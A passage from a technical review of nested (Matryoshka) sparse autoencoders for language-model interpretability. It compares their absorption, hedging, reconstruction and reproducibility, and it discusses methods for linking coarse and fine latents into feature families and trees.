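The largest remaining advantages were on two tests of concept removal. The first is spurious correlation removal. A classifier learns to recognise professions from deliberately biased data, in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. The test then deletes the latents most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession itself. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the score as the improvement relative to a classifier trained directly on the concept:

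$$S = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

Here $A_{base}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{abl}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of the directly trained classifier. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5, meaning the deletion closed half the gap.

The second test is targeted probe perturbation, which Leask and colleagues also used. It trains one classifier per class, deletes the latents that matter most for one class, and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others.

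The nested dictionaries did clearly better than all six alternatives on both tests. Chanin found serious faults in both tests, however, so the results are weak evidence that nested dictionaries would help a customer change one behaviour without changing others. He built artificial data with known features and scored a perfect dictionary alongside 35 trained ones. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the trained dictionaries scored higher than the perfect one when the test deleted ten latents. When it deleted 500, dictionaries closer to the truth tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64). On targeted probe perturbation, scores at ten latents had essentially no correlation with closeness to the truth, and scores at 500 fell as real dictionaries received more training.

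Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal as well as targeted probe perturbation, which undermines much of the Matryoshka paper's evidence about isolating concepts. He did not audit the absorption score, because it diagnoses a specific fault and is not meant as a general measure of quality. His findings therefore do not affect the absorption result of 0.05 against 0.49.

### Reconstruction, scaling and cost

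Nested dictionaries reconstruct activations slightly less well. At an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK dictionary. Some loss is expected because absorption is an efficient way to describe activations with few latents, and nested training discourages it. The loss matters less for the model's predictions. Bussmann and colleagues found that, at higher values of L0, the model predicted text about equally well when it continued its computation from either kind of dictionary's reconstruction.

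The most useful result for a publisher may be that nested dictionaries improved or stayed level on almost all measures as they grew, whereas the other designs often got worse. The comparison covered dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with scores averaged over three values of L0. The measures include the two that Chanin rejects, which weakens the evidence. It still suggests that a publisher can add narrow entries to a nested dictionary with less damage to the broad ones than in an ordinary dictionary.

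Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than ordinary training. Five separate dictionaries of the same widths would have 118,784 latents in total, 1.8 times as many as the nested dictionary. If compute grows roughly in proportion to width, training them would take about 80% more compute than training one ordinary dictionary of the full width, so nesting reduces training compute only modestly. It reduces labelling work more, because the smaller widths need no labels of their own and the publisher has 65,536 entries to describe instead of 118,784. Google DeepMind evidently found the extra training time acceptable, since it used a version of the method for Gemma Scope 2.

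### Two tests with known features

Bussmann and colleagues also tested nested dictionaries on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where the state of the board provides a list of features that the model should represent. They measured how well the board could be reconstructed from the latents and how closely individual latents matched the listed features. The nested dictionaries performed about as well as the other designs with up to 150 active latents, and slightly worse with more. The researchers note that 150 active latents is a lot for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions, and they give more weight to their results on Gemma.

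That may explain the decline at high L0, but not the lack of any benefit at lower L0. One possible reason is that facts about individual squares don't form the kind of hierarchy that nested training protects. If so, the method would help with broad categories but make little difference to a list of specific facts. The experiment didn't separate these possibilities.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a later and much larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, that did include hierarchies. They created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of them arranged in 128 trees. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, and scored each latent as a detector for its closest feature. The score, F1, combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. Nested dictionaries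 scored highest, peaking at about 0.88, and their directions also matched the true ones most closely. As on Gemma, they reconstructed activations poorly compared with the other designs.

The advantage persisted when the researchers made the trees deeper or changed how strongly features were correlated. At very low L0, though, the nested dictionaries did worse because many of their latents almost never fired. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.97, so even the best dictionary missed information available in the activations. The result supports nested training where features form trees, but the researchers built the trees into the data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of a language model's knowledge has that structure.

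### How far first letters stand in for other concepts

First letters are a convenient test because anyone can check the answer, as with Lin's list of Z words. Concepts such as deception and bias are harder to check, and they differ from first letters in other ways that could affect the result.

Many words begin with S, so a general S latent reduces the error on many tokens and has a good chance of being in an early group. Deception is much rarer in ordinary text, so its latent might end up in the last group, beside latents for particular kinds of deception, where nested training doesn't protect it from absorption. Nobody seems to have measured absorption separately for rare parent features in real nested dictionaries, although an auditor would probably care about those most.

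First letters also don't overlap, since each word has only one. A text can mention several fruits at once, and Zhang and colleagues predict that nested training has a disadvantage in such cases. In their earlier example, two fruits each have their own part, half as long as the part they share ($\alpha = 0.5$). An ordinary dictionary switches to a single "fruit" latent when the sparsity penalty exceeds 0.50. If an early latent in a nested dictionary already represents "fruit", activating another latent for one fruit's own part lowers the loss only while the penalty is below $\alpha^2$, or 0.25. At a penalty of 0.4, the ordinary dictionary would therefore represent both fruits separately, while the nested one would represent only "fruit".

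The prediction assumes that the early latent lines up with the family direction. In tests on artificial data, the boundary moved in the predicted direction. This doesn't contradict the first-letter results, because Zhang and colleagues mean something different by absorption. A dictionary can have very few hidden exceptions and still lose detail about the members of a concept, so a publisher would need to test for both.

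Some concepts may split for reasons unrelated to parents and children. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) study features that need more than one direction, such as the months, which form a ring in Mistral-7B's activations. If only one latent can fire for a two-dimensional feature, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed, so halving the error requires about twice as many latents. They extended the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts and found less absorption with their own design, which gives each feature several directions. Testing nested dictionaries on the same families would show whether the advantage of nesting carries over.

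Some evidence also comes from image models rather than spelling. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of dictionary on image representations and linked a parent latent to a child when the parent usually fired whenever the child did. Nested dictionaries again reduced the failures in which a parent does not fire. However, the parent often fired more weakly when its child fired strongly, which the researchers call soft absorption. Catalogues label a latent from its strongest examples, so soft absorption could leave a whole group of cases out of a parent's label even though the parent still fires on them.

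The hierarchy was also weak. With nested dictionary sizes, most of the linked latents were abstract, and parents were more general than their children about as often as expected by chance. A latent counted as more general if it fired on images that were less similar to one another, which may not match a person's judgement. The links also came from a procedure applied after training, and a different one might have found better pairs.

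A test on language models found little sign of the expected order either. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examines which latents are active when a model judges summaries by different criteria. If low-numbered latents are more general, the criteria should share more of them than of high-numbered ones. The researchers divided 16,384 latents from a nested Gemma 3 dictionary into five equal ranges. The first range had the most overlap between criteria, as expected, but the second had the least. The five ranges may not line up with the prefixes used in training, and five points are too few to establish a trend. In dictionaries for Qwen 3.5, included for comparison, overlap rose with the latent's number (a correlation of 0.60), but this could easily be chance.

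## How reliable the coarse levels of a nested dictionary are

One training run of a nested dictionary seems to give a publisher several catalogues, each a prefix of the full dictionary. The benchmark results for Gemma come from complete nested dictionaries, so they don't show how well a prefix works alone. A coarse catalogue should reconstruct the activations, and its latents should match the broad concepts in their labels. Ideally, training the dictionary again would produce the same latents.

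### Prefixes compared with separate dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues compared each prefix of a nested dictionary with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary that they trained separately at the same width and L0. The prefixes had 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 latents. L0 rose from 22 for the shortest prefix to 32 for the full dictionary, so about two thirds of the latents that fire on a typical token belong to the first sixteenth of the nested dictionary.

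The separate dictionaries explained more of the variance than the prefixes. They also seem to have preserved the model's predictions better, but this advantage shrank as the prefix grew. The shortest prefix, which a publisher would offer as the coarsest catalogue, therefore compared worst. One likely reason is that latents in a prefix have to work with all the later latents as well as with one another. The comparison did not test individual prefixes for absorption or label quality.

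A publisher can also get a short list by sorting an ordinary dictionary's latents by importance and keeping the top ones. Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared this pruning with nested training in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. Progressive coding means making a list that users can cut at any length with only a gradual loss of quality. Peter and Søgaard ranked the ordinary latents by mean squared activation, which favours latents that fire often and strongly. They trained their nested dictionaries on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents.

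At the same length, the nested dictionaries reconstructed activations better than the pruned ones and preserved more of the model's ability to predict text. The first 16,384 latents of either kind of 65,536-wide dictionary did better than a separate dictionary of 16,384, which conflicts with the result from Bussmann and colleagues. But a 32,768-wide ordinary dictionary pruned to 16,384 did better still, so a short list seems to perform worse when it is taken from a much longer one. This may explain the conflict, because the shortest prefix was a quarter of the dictionary in this study and a sixteenth in the Bussmann study. The dictionaries were trained on only 50 million tokens, so longer runs might change the ranking.

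Pruning had one advantage in that ordinary latents were easier to label. Peter and Søgaard had a language model predict each latent's firing strength from its label, and the predictions were more accurate for ordinary dictionaries than for nested ones. Within a nested dictionary, coarse latents had better labels than fine ones. The average correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.74 at the innermost level and 0.57 at the outermost.

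### How a narrow dictionary mixes features

A prefix can have good labels and reasonable reconstruction while its latents still contain parts of other features. According to *Feature Hedging*, this happens because a dictionary with too few latents to represent each feature separately can lower its squared error by mixing a missing feature into the latent for a correlated one.

Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose 20% of tokens are punctuation marks other than commas, with activation $p$, and 5% are commas, with activation $p + c$. The other tokens have an activation of zero. The dictionary has room for one latent, with a direction of length 1 proportional to $p + tc$. It fires with a strength equal to the activation's component in that direction. The average squared error is then

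$$E(t) = \frac{0.20\,t^2 + 0.05\,(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

When $t = 0$, the latent is a pure punctuation latent, and all the error comes from commas. A small increase in $t$ lowers the error on commas roughly in proportion to $t$, but raises the error on other marks only in proportion to $t^2$. Some mixing therefore helps whenever commas occur. Here the best value of $t$ is about 0.24.

| Direction of the single latent, before scaling | Squared error on other marks | Squared error on commas | Average over all tokens |
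|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| $p + 0.24c$ | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |
| $p + c$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.100 |

The researchers trained a one-latent autoencoder on artificial features with these frequencies. Its latent was about a quarter as similar to the child's direction as to the parent's, close to the calculated 0.24. Increasing the sparsity penalty did not help, because adding some of the child to the latent doesn't make it fire on more inputs.

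This latent would fire 24% more strongly on commas than on other marks, so its top examples in a catalogue would probably be mostly commas. Someone labelling it from those examples might call it a comma latent, even though it fires on all punctuation. Steering with it would also push the model towards commas in particular.

Absorption requires a parent and a child, but hedging can happen between any two correlated features. If the features tend to occur together but can also occur separately, a strong enough sparsity penalty can sometimes prevent hedging. If they tend not to occur together, the latent gains a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty doesn't help. In both cases, an autoencoder with two latents recovered the features perfectly, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

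### Measuring hedging at different widths

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, then giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the old one. They trained a dictionary of $L$ latents, added 64 new latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the additions. The hedging degree is

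$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{new}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{rand}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s decoder direction in the extended dictionary and in the copy. $P_{new}$ keeps only the part of this difference that the new latents' directions can describe. $P_{rand}$ does the same with 64 random directions, to account for chance.

The researchers used decoder directions because absorption mainly affects which inputs make the parent latent fire. In one dictionary of 8,192 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a single added latent learned to detect stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files.

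*Feature Hedging* reports measurements of hedging on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far greater in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero. Width affected hedging much more than L0 or the choice of layer did. In an earlier experiment, the researchers started with 64 latents and added 64 at a time until they had 512. About 40 to 50% of the change in the old latents lay in directions the new latents could describe, compared with about 2% for random directions.

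The exact trend with width is somewhat uncertain, because adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the wide dictionary, the new latents may be related to very few of the old ones, which lowers the average even if many old latents contain parts of features that are still missing. A low hedging degree at 65,536 therefore doesn't mean that the entries are nearly pure.

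### Why preventing absorption can increase hedging

The first level of a nested dictionary has to reconstruct activations without the later latents, so hedging can lower its error just as it can in a separate narrow dictionary. The first latent in the nested punctuation example hedged because mixing in all three marks lowered its error from 1.00 to 0.67.

The researchers also repeated the original Matryoshka work's artificial test, which has 20 features, but with fixed prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents. The three first-level latents recovered the three parent features, as intended, but each also contained parts of that parent's child features.

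Hedging and absorption push a parent latent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging makes the latent respond more strongly when a child is present, whereas absorption makes it respond less or not at all. *Feature Hedging* proposes using one to offset the other, by giving the error at each level its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

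Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The loss is the standard nested loss if every weight is 1, and an ordinary dictionary's loss if only the last weight is above zero.

The researchers tested how the weight on the first level's error affects a parent feature with three equally common children. With a weight of zero, the parent latent showed absorption, and when only the first level's error trained it, it showed hedging. A weight of 0.25 almost cancelled both effects. However, the researchers started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this weight keeps the dictionary close to that solution, but not that training would find it from another starting point.

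A single weight also can't suit every child. When the three children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, the best weight was about 0.17. Even at that weight, the parent latent still contained some of the most common child and partly failed to respond to the rarest. The missed responses are a problem for an auditor, because the rare case may be the one that matters.

On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained dictionaries with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, multiplying each level's weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. They trained ten copies for each factor. Dictionaries with a factor of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than both standard nested dictionaries and ordinary ones on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. Chanin's later audit rejected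 targeted probe perturbation as a metric, so the probing and splitting results are better evidence. They suggest that the standard weights protect broad latents a little too strongly.

### Changing the loss with snap loss

The same researchers also tried to remove the incentive to hedge. Squared error favours hedging because it penalises one large error much more than several small ones. Their Snap loss uses squared error at the start of training, then switches partway through to the unsquared length of the error vector.

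In the punctuation example, the pure latent has an average error length of 0.05 and the mixed latent has 0.08, so the pure one becomes the better choice. This depends on how often punctuation appears without a comma. For a small amount of mixing, the average error length is approximately

$$0.05 + (0.20 - 0.05)\,t$$

which rises with $t$ only because other marks are more common than commas. If commas were more common, mixing would lower the error length as well.

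Snap loss removed hedging in the two-feature tests and nearly removed it in the nested test with 20 features. It worked less well with more correlated features. In a test with 20 features and five latents, it helped when the features without their own latents each occurred about 10% of the time, but not at 15%. It also failed when a parent always occurred with at least one of its 14 children. Real punctuation is like this, since every punctuation mark is of a particular kind.

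The researchers trained nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with and without snap loss, using five random starts for each. They could not distinguish the two versions on absorption, probing or concept removal. They attribute this to hedging in real models being either too strong for snap loss to fix or too weak to notice. The benchmarks may also be poor at detecting hedging, since most don't specifically test the coarse levels.

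### What the designer's settings change

The coarse levels also depend on settings unrelated to the model being studied. Bussmann and colleagues changed these settings one at a time and trained each dictionary on 200 million tokens. The dictionaries had about 65,000 latents, except in the random-prefix test, where they had 16,000. The table compares each change with the standard design, which has five fixed prefixes and equal weights. It leaves out spurious correlation removal, which Chanin found unreliable in an audit.

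| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each error by the number of latents its group adds | the model's predictions, to about the level of an ordinary dictionary | absorption |
| Three groups | the model's predictions | absorption |
| Ten groups | absorption, slightly | the model's predictions and the label scores |
| Random prefixes | nothing clear | sparse probing, slightly |
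| Block gradients between levels | absorption at low L0 | the model's predictions and sparse probing |

The weighting result may be compatible with the benefits of a smaller weight in *Feature Hedging*, because the two changes differ greatly in size. With the standard five prefixes, weighting by group size reduces the first prefix's share of the total weight from 20% to 3%, while a factor of 0.75 reduces it only to about 10%. A moderate reduction may help even if a drastic one brings absorption back.

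The experiment did not vary the number of groups separately from their size. In dictionaries of 65,536 latents, the first group had 8,192 latents in the three-group version, 2,048 in the standard version and 384 in the ten-group version. The lower label scores with ten groups could therefore come from the much narrower first group, where hedging is likely to be worse.

With gradients blocked, errors at the outer levels can no longer change the inner latents. This removes the pressure towards absorption, but also the pressure that would have offset hedging. That would explain why absorption decreased while probing performance got worse.

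The evidence on random prefixes is mixed. Peter and Søgaard got better results when they drew prefix lengths at random throughout training than when they fixed them. But they measured reconstruction at many cutoffs, which is what random prefixes train a dictionary for, while Bussmann and colleagues used benchmarks that score the complete dictionary. With fixed prefixes, average squared activation formed plateaus, one for each group. A user who cuts the list in the middle of a group gets an arbitrary part of that group, so a publisher needs to state where the groups begin and end.

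The loss that revives inactive latents can also affect the coarse levels. The standard version trains an inactive latent on the error left by the complete dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the first 128 latents alone leave a much larger error, so an inactive latent in that group gets the wrong training signal. Computing this loss separately for each prefix worked better on their artificial data, especially at low L0.

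### A release with narrower levels

The researchers who described hedging later published nested dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B, covering nearly every layer of the two Gemma 2 models. Each dictionary has levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They made the inner levels narrower than in the original work, and each level four times as wide as the last, to make the model's most frequent features easier to study. Neuronpedia hosts some of these dictionaries.

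A coarse catalogue of 128 entries is attractive because a person can read all of it. But three of the five levels are in the range where the researchers found the most hedging, and they acknowledge that hedging may distort these latents. One first-level latent at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B responds to prepositions and similar linking words, but they describe it as very noisy. They left gradients unblocked so that some pressure towards absorption would offset the hedging.

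The researchers released versions for Gemma-2-2B with and without snap loss. At layer 12, both versions explain 72.6% of the variance, and the researchers don't expect users to notice much practical difference.

### Whether the same coarse latents return

Latents that fire often are generally more reproducible. In ordinary dictionaries for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that returned in nearly every run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, versus 0.18% for those that almost never returned. The early latents of a nested dictionary tend to fire often, so they may also be more reproducible.

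Their study also tested a dictionary that nests levels of sparsity instead of width, so that it has to work with different numbers of active latents. At an L0 of 64, 72% of its latents returned in nearly every run, compared with 52% for an ordinary TopK dictionary, but it explained 87.6% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK. Nesting can therefore make a dictionary more reproducible, but this result doesn't show that nesting by width does.

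*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) tested width directly. They trained nested dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B from nine random starts and matched the latents between each pair of runs. They then measured the average similarity of the matched directions and how well the order of the matched latents agreed between the two dictionaries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

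In dictionaries with fixed prefixes, agreement on the order of the first 128 latents was close to 0. This is harmless for a catalogue, because those latents form a single group and their order is arbitrary. For longer prefixes, agreement rose to about 0.5. Some of the disagreement there also comes from arbitrary order within groups, so the figure doesn't measure how many latents moved from a coarse level to a finer one.

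Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter design in which every latent marks the end of a prefix. Agreement between runs in the order of latents rose to nearly 0.8, and the early latents matched more closely between runs than in the nested designs. The later latents matched less closely, and training took more compute. On Pythia-70M, the nested dictionaries with fixed prefixes had more similar latents across runs than the stricter design, but the order of those latents was less consistent.

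In another test, with 100 artificial features, the average similarity between runs was 0.54 for nested dictionaries with fixed prefixes, 0.57 for ordinary dictionaries and 0.66 for the stricter design. Nesting with fixed prefixes therefore did not make the latents more reproducible in this test.

A publisher could instead find useful coarse latents once and reuse them. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a repeated procedure for this, starting from a public nested dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

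1. They score each latent in the smallest reconstruction by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to its decoder direction. The result estimates how much the latent matters to the model's predictions.
2. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. They copy the encoder directions of this set into a new dictionary and freeze them. Everything else starts again from random values.
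4. They train the new dictionary and repeat the selection.

After seven rounds of training, the core consisted of the 197 latents that the last two selections had in common. A control dictionary trained with 197 random encoder directions in place of the core gradually stopped using them, while the dictionary with the selected core kept using it. The selected directions are evidently useful, but this doesn't show that independent runs would find them, because each round started with the core from the previous one.

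How many latents survived also depended on sparsity. In shorter tests, many survived from one round to the next when 160 or 320 latents outside the core could fire per token. Few survived when the limit was 20 to 80, and training collapsed at 640. The L0 that Google DeepMind recommends for most users of Gemma Scope 2 is within the 20 to 80 range.

Martin-Linares and Ling then reused the core in new dictionaries at six sparsity settings, from 20 to 640. Absorption and some other scores matched or improved on those of standard nested dictionaries, but label scores fell sharply at the sparsest settings. A publisher could use such a core to keep the same coarse entries in several releases, but only the encoder directions stay fixed. Each latent's firing threshold and decoder direction can change with every new dictionary, so the publisher would still need to recheck the labels and steering effects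 each time.

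## Linking coarse and fine features after training

Nested training requires training a new dictionary. It takes less work to keep the existing dictionaries and link their entries, so that the page for a broad latent also lists the narrower ones that belong with it. A feature family is a parent latent shown together with its presumed children. Adding these links doesn't change any label, address or steering effect. The publisher can work them out from decoder directions and firing records, but it is hard to decide which latents to link.

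### What a link between two latents can mean

A link between a broad latent and a narrow one could mean any of these:

- Their decoder directions are similar, so both change the activation in a similar way.
- They fire on the same text.
- The narrow concept is a kind of the broad one, as a comma is a kind of punctuation mark.

Family views use directions or firing because no formula measures the last of these, which most readers of a catalogue would assume. Neuronpedia ranks related latents by direction. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* also compares directions, because a latent's decoder determines its effect on the rest of the model. It mentions firing on the same data as the alternative.

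The punctuation example shows how far the two measures can disagree. The table gives each latent's direction in brackets.

| Pair of latents | Similarity of directions | Share of the comma latent's firings on which the other fires | Should a catalogue link them as child and parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma only ($c$); all punctuation ($p$) | 0 | 100% | yes |
| comma with punctuation merged in ($p + c$); punctuation except commas ($p + (s + q)/2$) | 0.58 | 0% | yes |
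| comma with punctuation merged in ($p + c$); full stop with punctuation merged in ($p + s$) | 0.50 | 0% | no |

When the dictionary separates the two features cleanly, the link can be found from which latents fire together, but not from how similar their directions are. After absorption, it can no longer be found from firing. The parent's direction also no longer has to fit commas and leans towards the other two marks, so the parent is hardly more similar to the merged comma latent (0.58) than another child is (0.50). A family view based on firing within one dictionary therefore tends to leave out the cases missing from the parent latent, which are the ones an auditor most needs to see.

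Two latents can have similar directions and firing patterns but different labels. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained separate dictionaries on astronomy and computer science abstracts. They found ten pairs of latents, one from each field, with nearly identical directions (similarity above 0.95) and very similar firing (0.91 on average) but little overlap in meaning. One pair was labeled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". Both latents may respond to a broader idea of parts within a whole, with each label describing only its own field's version.

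### Feature families within one dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues introduced feature families to help people browse feature dictionaries. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each of 272,000 astronomy and 153,000 computer science abstracts into one vector. For each field, they focused on dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active latents per abstract. Two latents "fire together" if they fire on the same abstract, a looser connection than firing on the same token.

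They find the families in five steps:

1. They keep only latents whose labels predict their firing well.
2. For each pair, they count the abstracts on which both latents fire and divide by the number on which one of them fires. They drop the link if the result is below 0.1.
3. They build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the strongest links without forming any loops.
4. They point each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. A latent with no arrow pointing to it heads a family, which consists of every latent that can be reached from it by following the arrows.
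5. They remove the parents and repeat the procedure, for three rounds in total, to find smaller families inside the larger ones. They then remove near-duplicate families.

The threshold of 0.1 is low. If a comma latent fired with a punctuation latent only a tenth of the time, most people would not call punctuation its parent. The arrows also depend on the assumption that the more frequent latent is more general, which isn't always true.

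The researchers built a website, SAErch.ai, where users can explore the results. The page for a family has a table of the parent and its children, showing how often each child fires with the parent and how well its label predicts its firing. Below the table, a graph uses larger circles for more frequent latents, stronger colours for better labels, and arrows from general to specific. The page for a single latent separately lists the latents that correlate with it, those that fire on the same abstracts, and the most similar ones in the smaller dictionaries. Keeping these lists separate is a good choice because users can see what kind of evidence supports each connection.

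To evaluate a family, the researchers had GPT-4o write one description from its members' labels, then use that description to predict which abstracts would activate the family. They also compared how often children fire with their parent and how often they fire with one another. In a true hierarchy of distinct children, they should fire with their parent much more often. The table gives the median prediction score (F1), the median ratio between the two firing rates, and the share of latents that belong to a family with a reliable description.

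| Field | Latents | Prediction score | Parent-child firing relative to child-child firing | Latents in a reliable family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 0.86 | 11.0 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 0.86 | 11.8 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 0.80 | 6.9 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 0.73 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 0.73 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 41% |

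The astronomy families look like hierarchies. In the largest computer science dictionary, however, children fire with one another almost as often as with their parent, even though the descriptions score better than in the two smaller dictionaries. A good description shows that the members share a topic, not that one is the parent of the others. The firing ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure selected the families by how often their members fire together. In every dictionary, most latents belong to no reliable family, so someone browsing by family would miss most of them.

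The researchers also tested families as controls for a search engine. They turned all the latents in a family up or down together, and a language model tried to identify the change from the new search results. It identified these changes about as well as changes to single latents. Turning families down worked better than having a language model rewrite the search query, but turning families up did not. The researchers suggest that removing a general concept means removing all its narrower versions, whereas adding the concept doesn't require every version to be present. Family controls may therefore be more useful to customers who want to suppress a behaviour than to those who want to encourage it.

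### A tree across several dictionary sizes

Bussmann and colleagues built a viewer that links latents across dictionaries of different sizes. They trained separate dictionaries of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents for a small language model trained on children's stories. A user picks a latent in a small dictionary, and the viewer shows its likely children in the next size up, then their children, and so on.

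This approach can find families that we would miss by looking at firing patterns within one dictionary. For example, the latent for female words in the 300-latent dictionary still fires on "Lily". Starting from that latent, the viewer can show two latents from the 1,000-latent dictionary side by side: the separate Lily latent and the female-words latent that no longer fires on "Lily". The researchers designed the trees to reveal absorption in this way.

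The links use a version of masked cosine similarity, a measure that Bricken and colleagues introduced. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the firing strengths of a possible parent and child on token $t$. The viewer calculates

$$s = \frac{\sum_{t:\,b_t>0} a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,b_t>0} a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,b_t>0} b_t^2}} \times \frac{\max b}{\max a}$$

and draws a link if $s$ is above 0.6. The sums include only tokens on which the child fires. A punctuation latent should fire on many tokens that aren't commas, and those tokens should not count against the link. The original measure also does the calculation on the tokens where the other latent fires and takes the larger result, which gives the same score in both directions and so can't show which latent is the parent.

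A threshold of 0.6 is less strict than it sounds. If the parent and child always fired with the same fixed strength, the score would be the square root of the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires, so a score of 0.6 would mean that the parent fires on only 36% of them. Real firing strengths vary, so the viewer's links don't follow this rule exactly. The viewer also compares only neighbouring dictionary sizes, so a latent at the bottom of a tree may rarely fire on the same tokens as the one at the top.

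The last factor in the formula, the ratio of maximum strengths, was meant to reduce the score of latents that barely fire, but it may not have helped. *Tree SAE* compares four versions of the measure, with and without this factor, and using either firing strengths or just whether each latent fires. The viewer's version did worst at finding parents and children with related meanings. The best version dropped the factor and used only whether each latent fires.

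A latent can score above the threshold with several possible parents, but the viewer shows it only under the one with the highest score. Suppose the Lily latent scores 0.81 with a latent for female words and 0.79 with a latent for names (both scores are invented). It then appears only under female words, and a user who opens the names latent might conclude that it has an exception for Lily, although the hidden link is almost as strong as the one shown. A slightly different sample of text could reverse the two scores and move Lily under names. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that this step hides some of the structure and advise against reading the trees as a complete picture of the model. A catalogue could avoid the problem by listing every parent above the threshold, but its pages would be more cluttered.

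### False families

Links based on firing depend on what *Tree SAE* calls activation coverage. If a child fires on $n_C$ tokens and the parent also fires on $n_{PC}$ of them, the coverage is

$$\frac{n_{PC}}{n_C}$$

A coverage of 1 means the child never fires without the parent. According to the paper, true families need high coverage, but unrelated latents can also have high coverage.

One of its examples is a latent that fires on about 20% of tokens. Its direction is close to the direction in which the activations vary most, and the researchers could find no meaning in the tokens that activate it. Yet most of the less frequent latents with clear meanings fire only when it does, whereas chance alone would give a coverage of only about 20%. A family view would therefore make it the parent of most of them. The overlap may be partly due to the paper's own dictionary design, in which some latents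 can fire only alongside an assigned parent.

Weak firing can also produce wrong links. Another latent fires mainly on time expressions such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage correctly gives it two children for more specific time expressions, but also gives it a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent fires only weakly. Masked cosine similarity may also miss this. If the parent fires at a tenth of the child's strength on every token, the cosine is still 1, because it depends on the pattern of firing, not its overall level.

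An example with invented counts shows how the choice of threshold changes a family. Suppose a time latent fires on 10,000 of a million tokens, and four other latents are possible children. The last two columns give the number of shared firings, with coverage in brackets.

| Possible child | Firings | Shared with the time latent at any strength | Shared with the time latent above 10% of its maximum |
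|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 400 | 388 (0.97) | 380 (0.95) |
| months | 600 | 510 (0.85) | 420 (0.70) |
| deadlines | 500 | 325 (0.65) | 310 (0.62) |
| political parties | 300 | 285 (0.95) | 12 (0.04) |

The same counts give five different families:

| Coverage required | Children, counting any firing | Children, counting only firing above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | weekdays, political parties | weekdays |
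| 0.8 | weekdays, months, political parties | weekdays |
| 0.6 | weekdays, months, deadlines, political parties | weekdays, months, deadlines |

If any firing counts, no coverage threshold can keep months and exclude political parties, because parties have higher coverage. Ignoring weak firing removes the parties but also lowers the coverage of months, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes months too. Whether deadlines belong in the family depends on what the user wants to know about time. The publisher has to choose both the minimum firing strength and the coverage threshold, and the studied model doesn't determine either.

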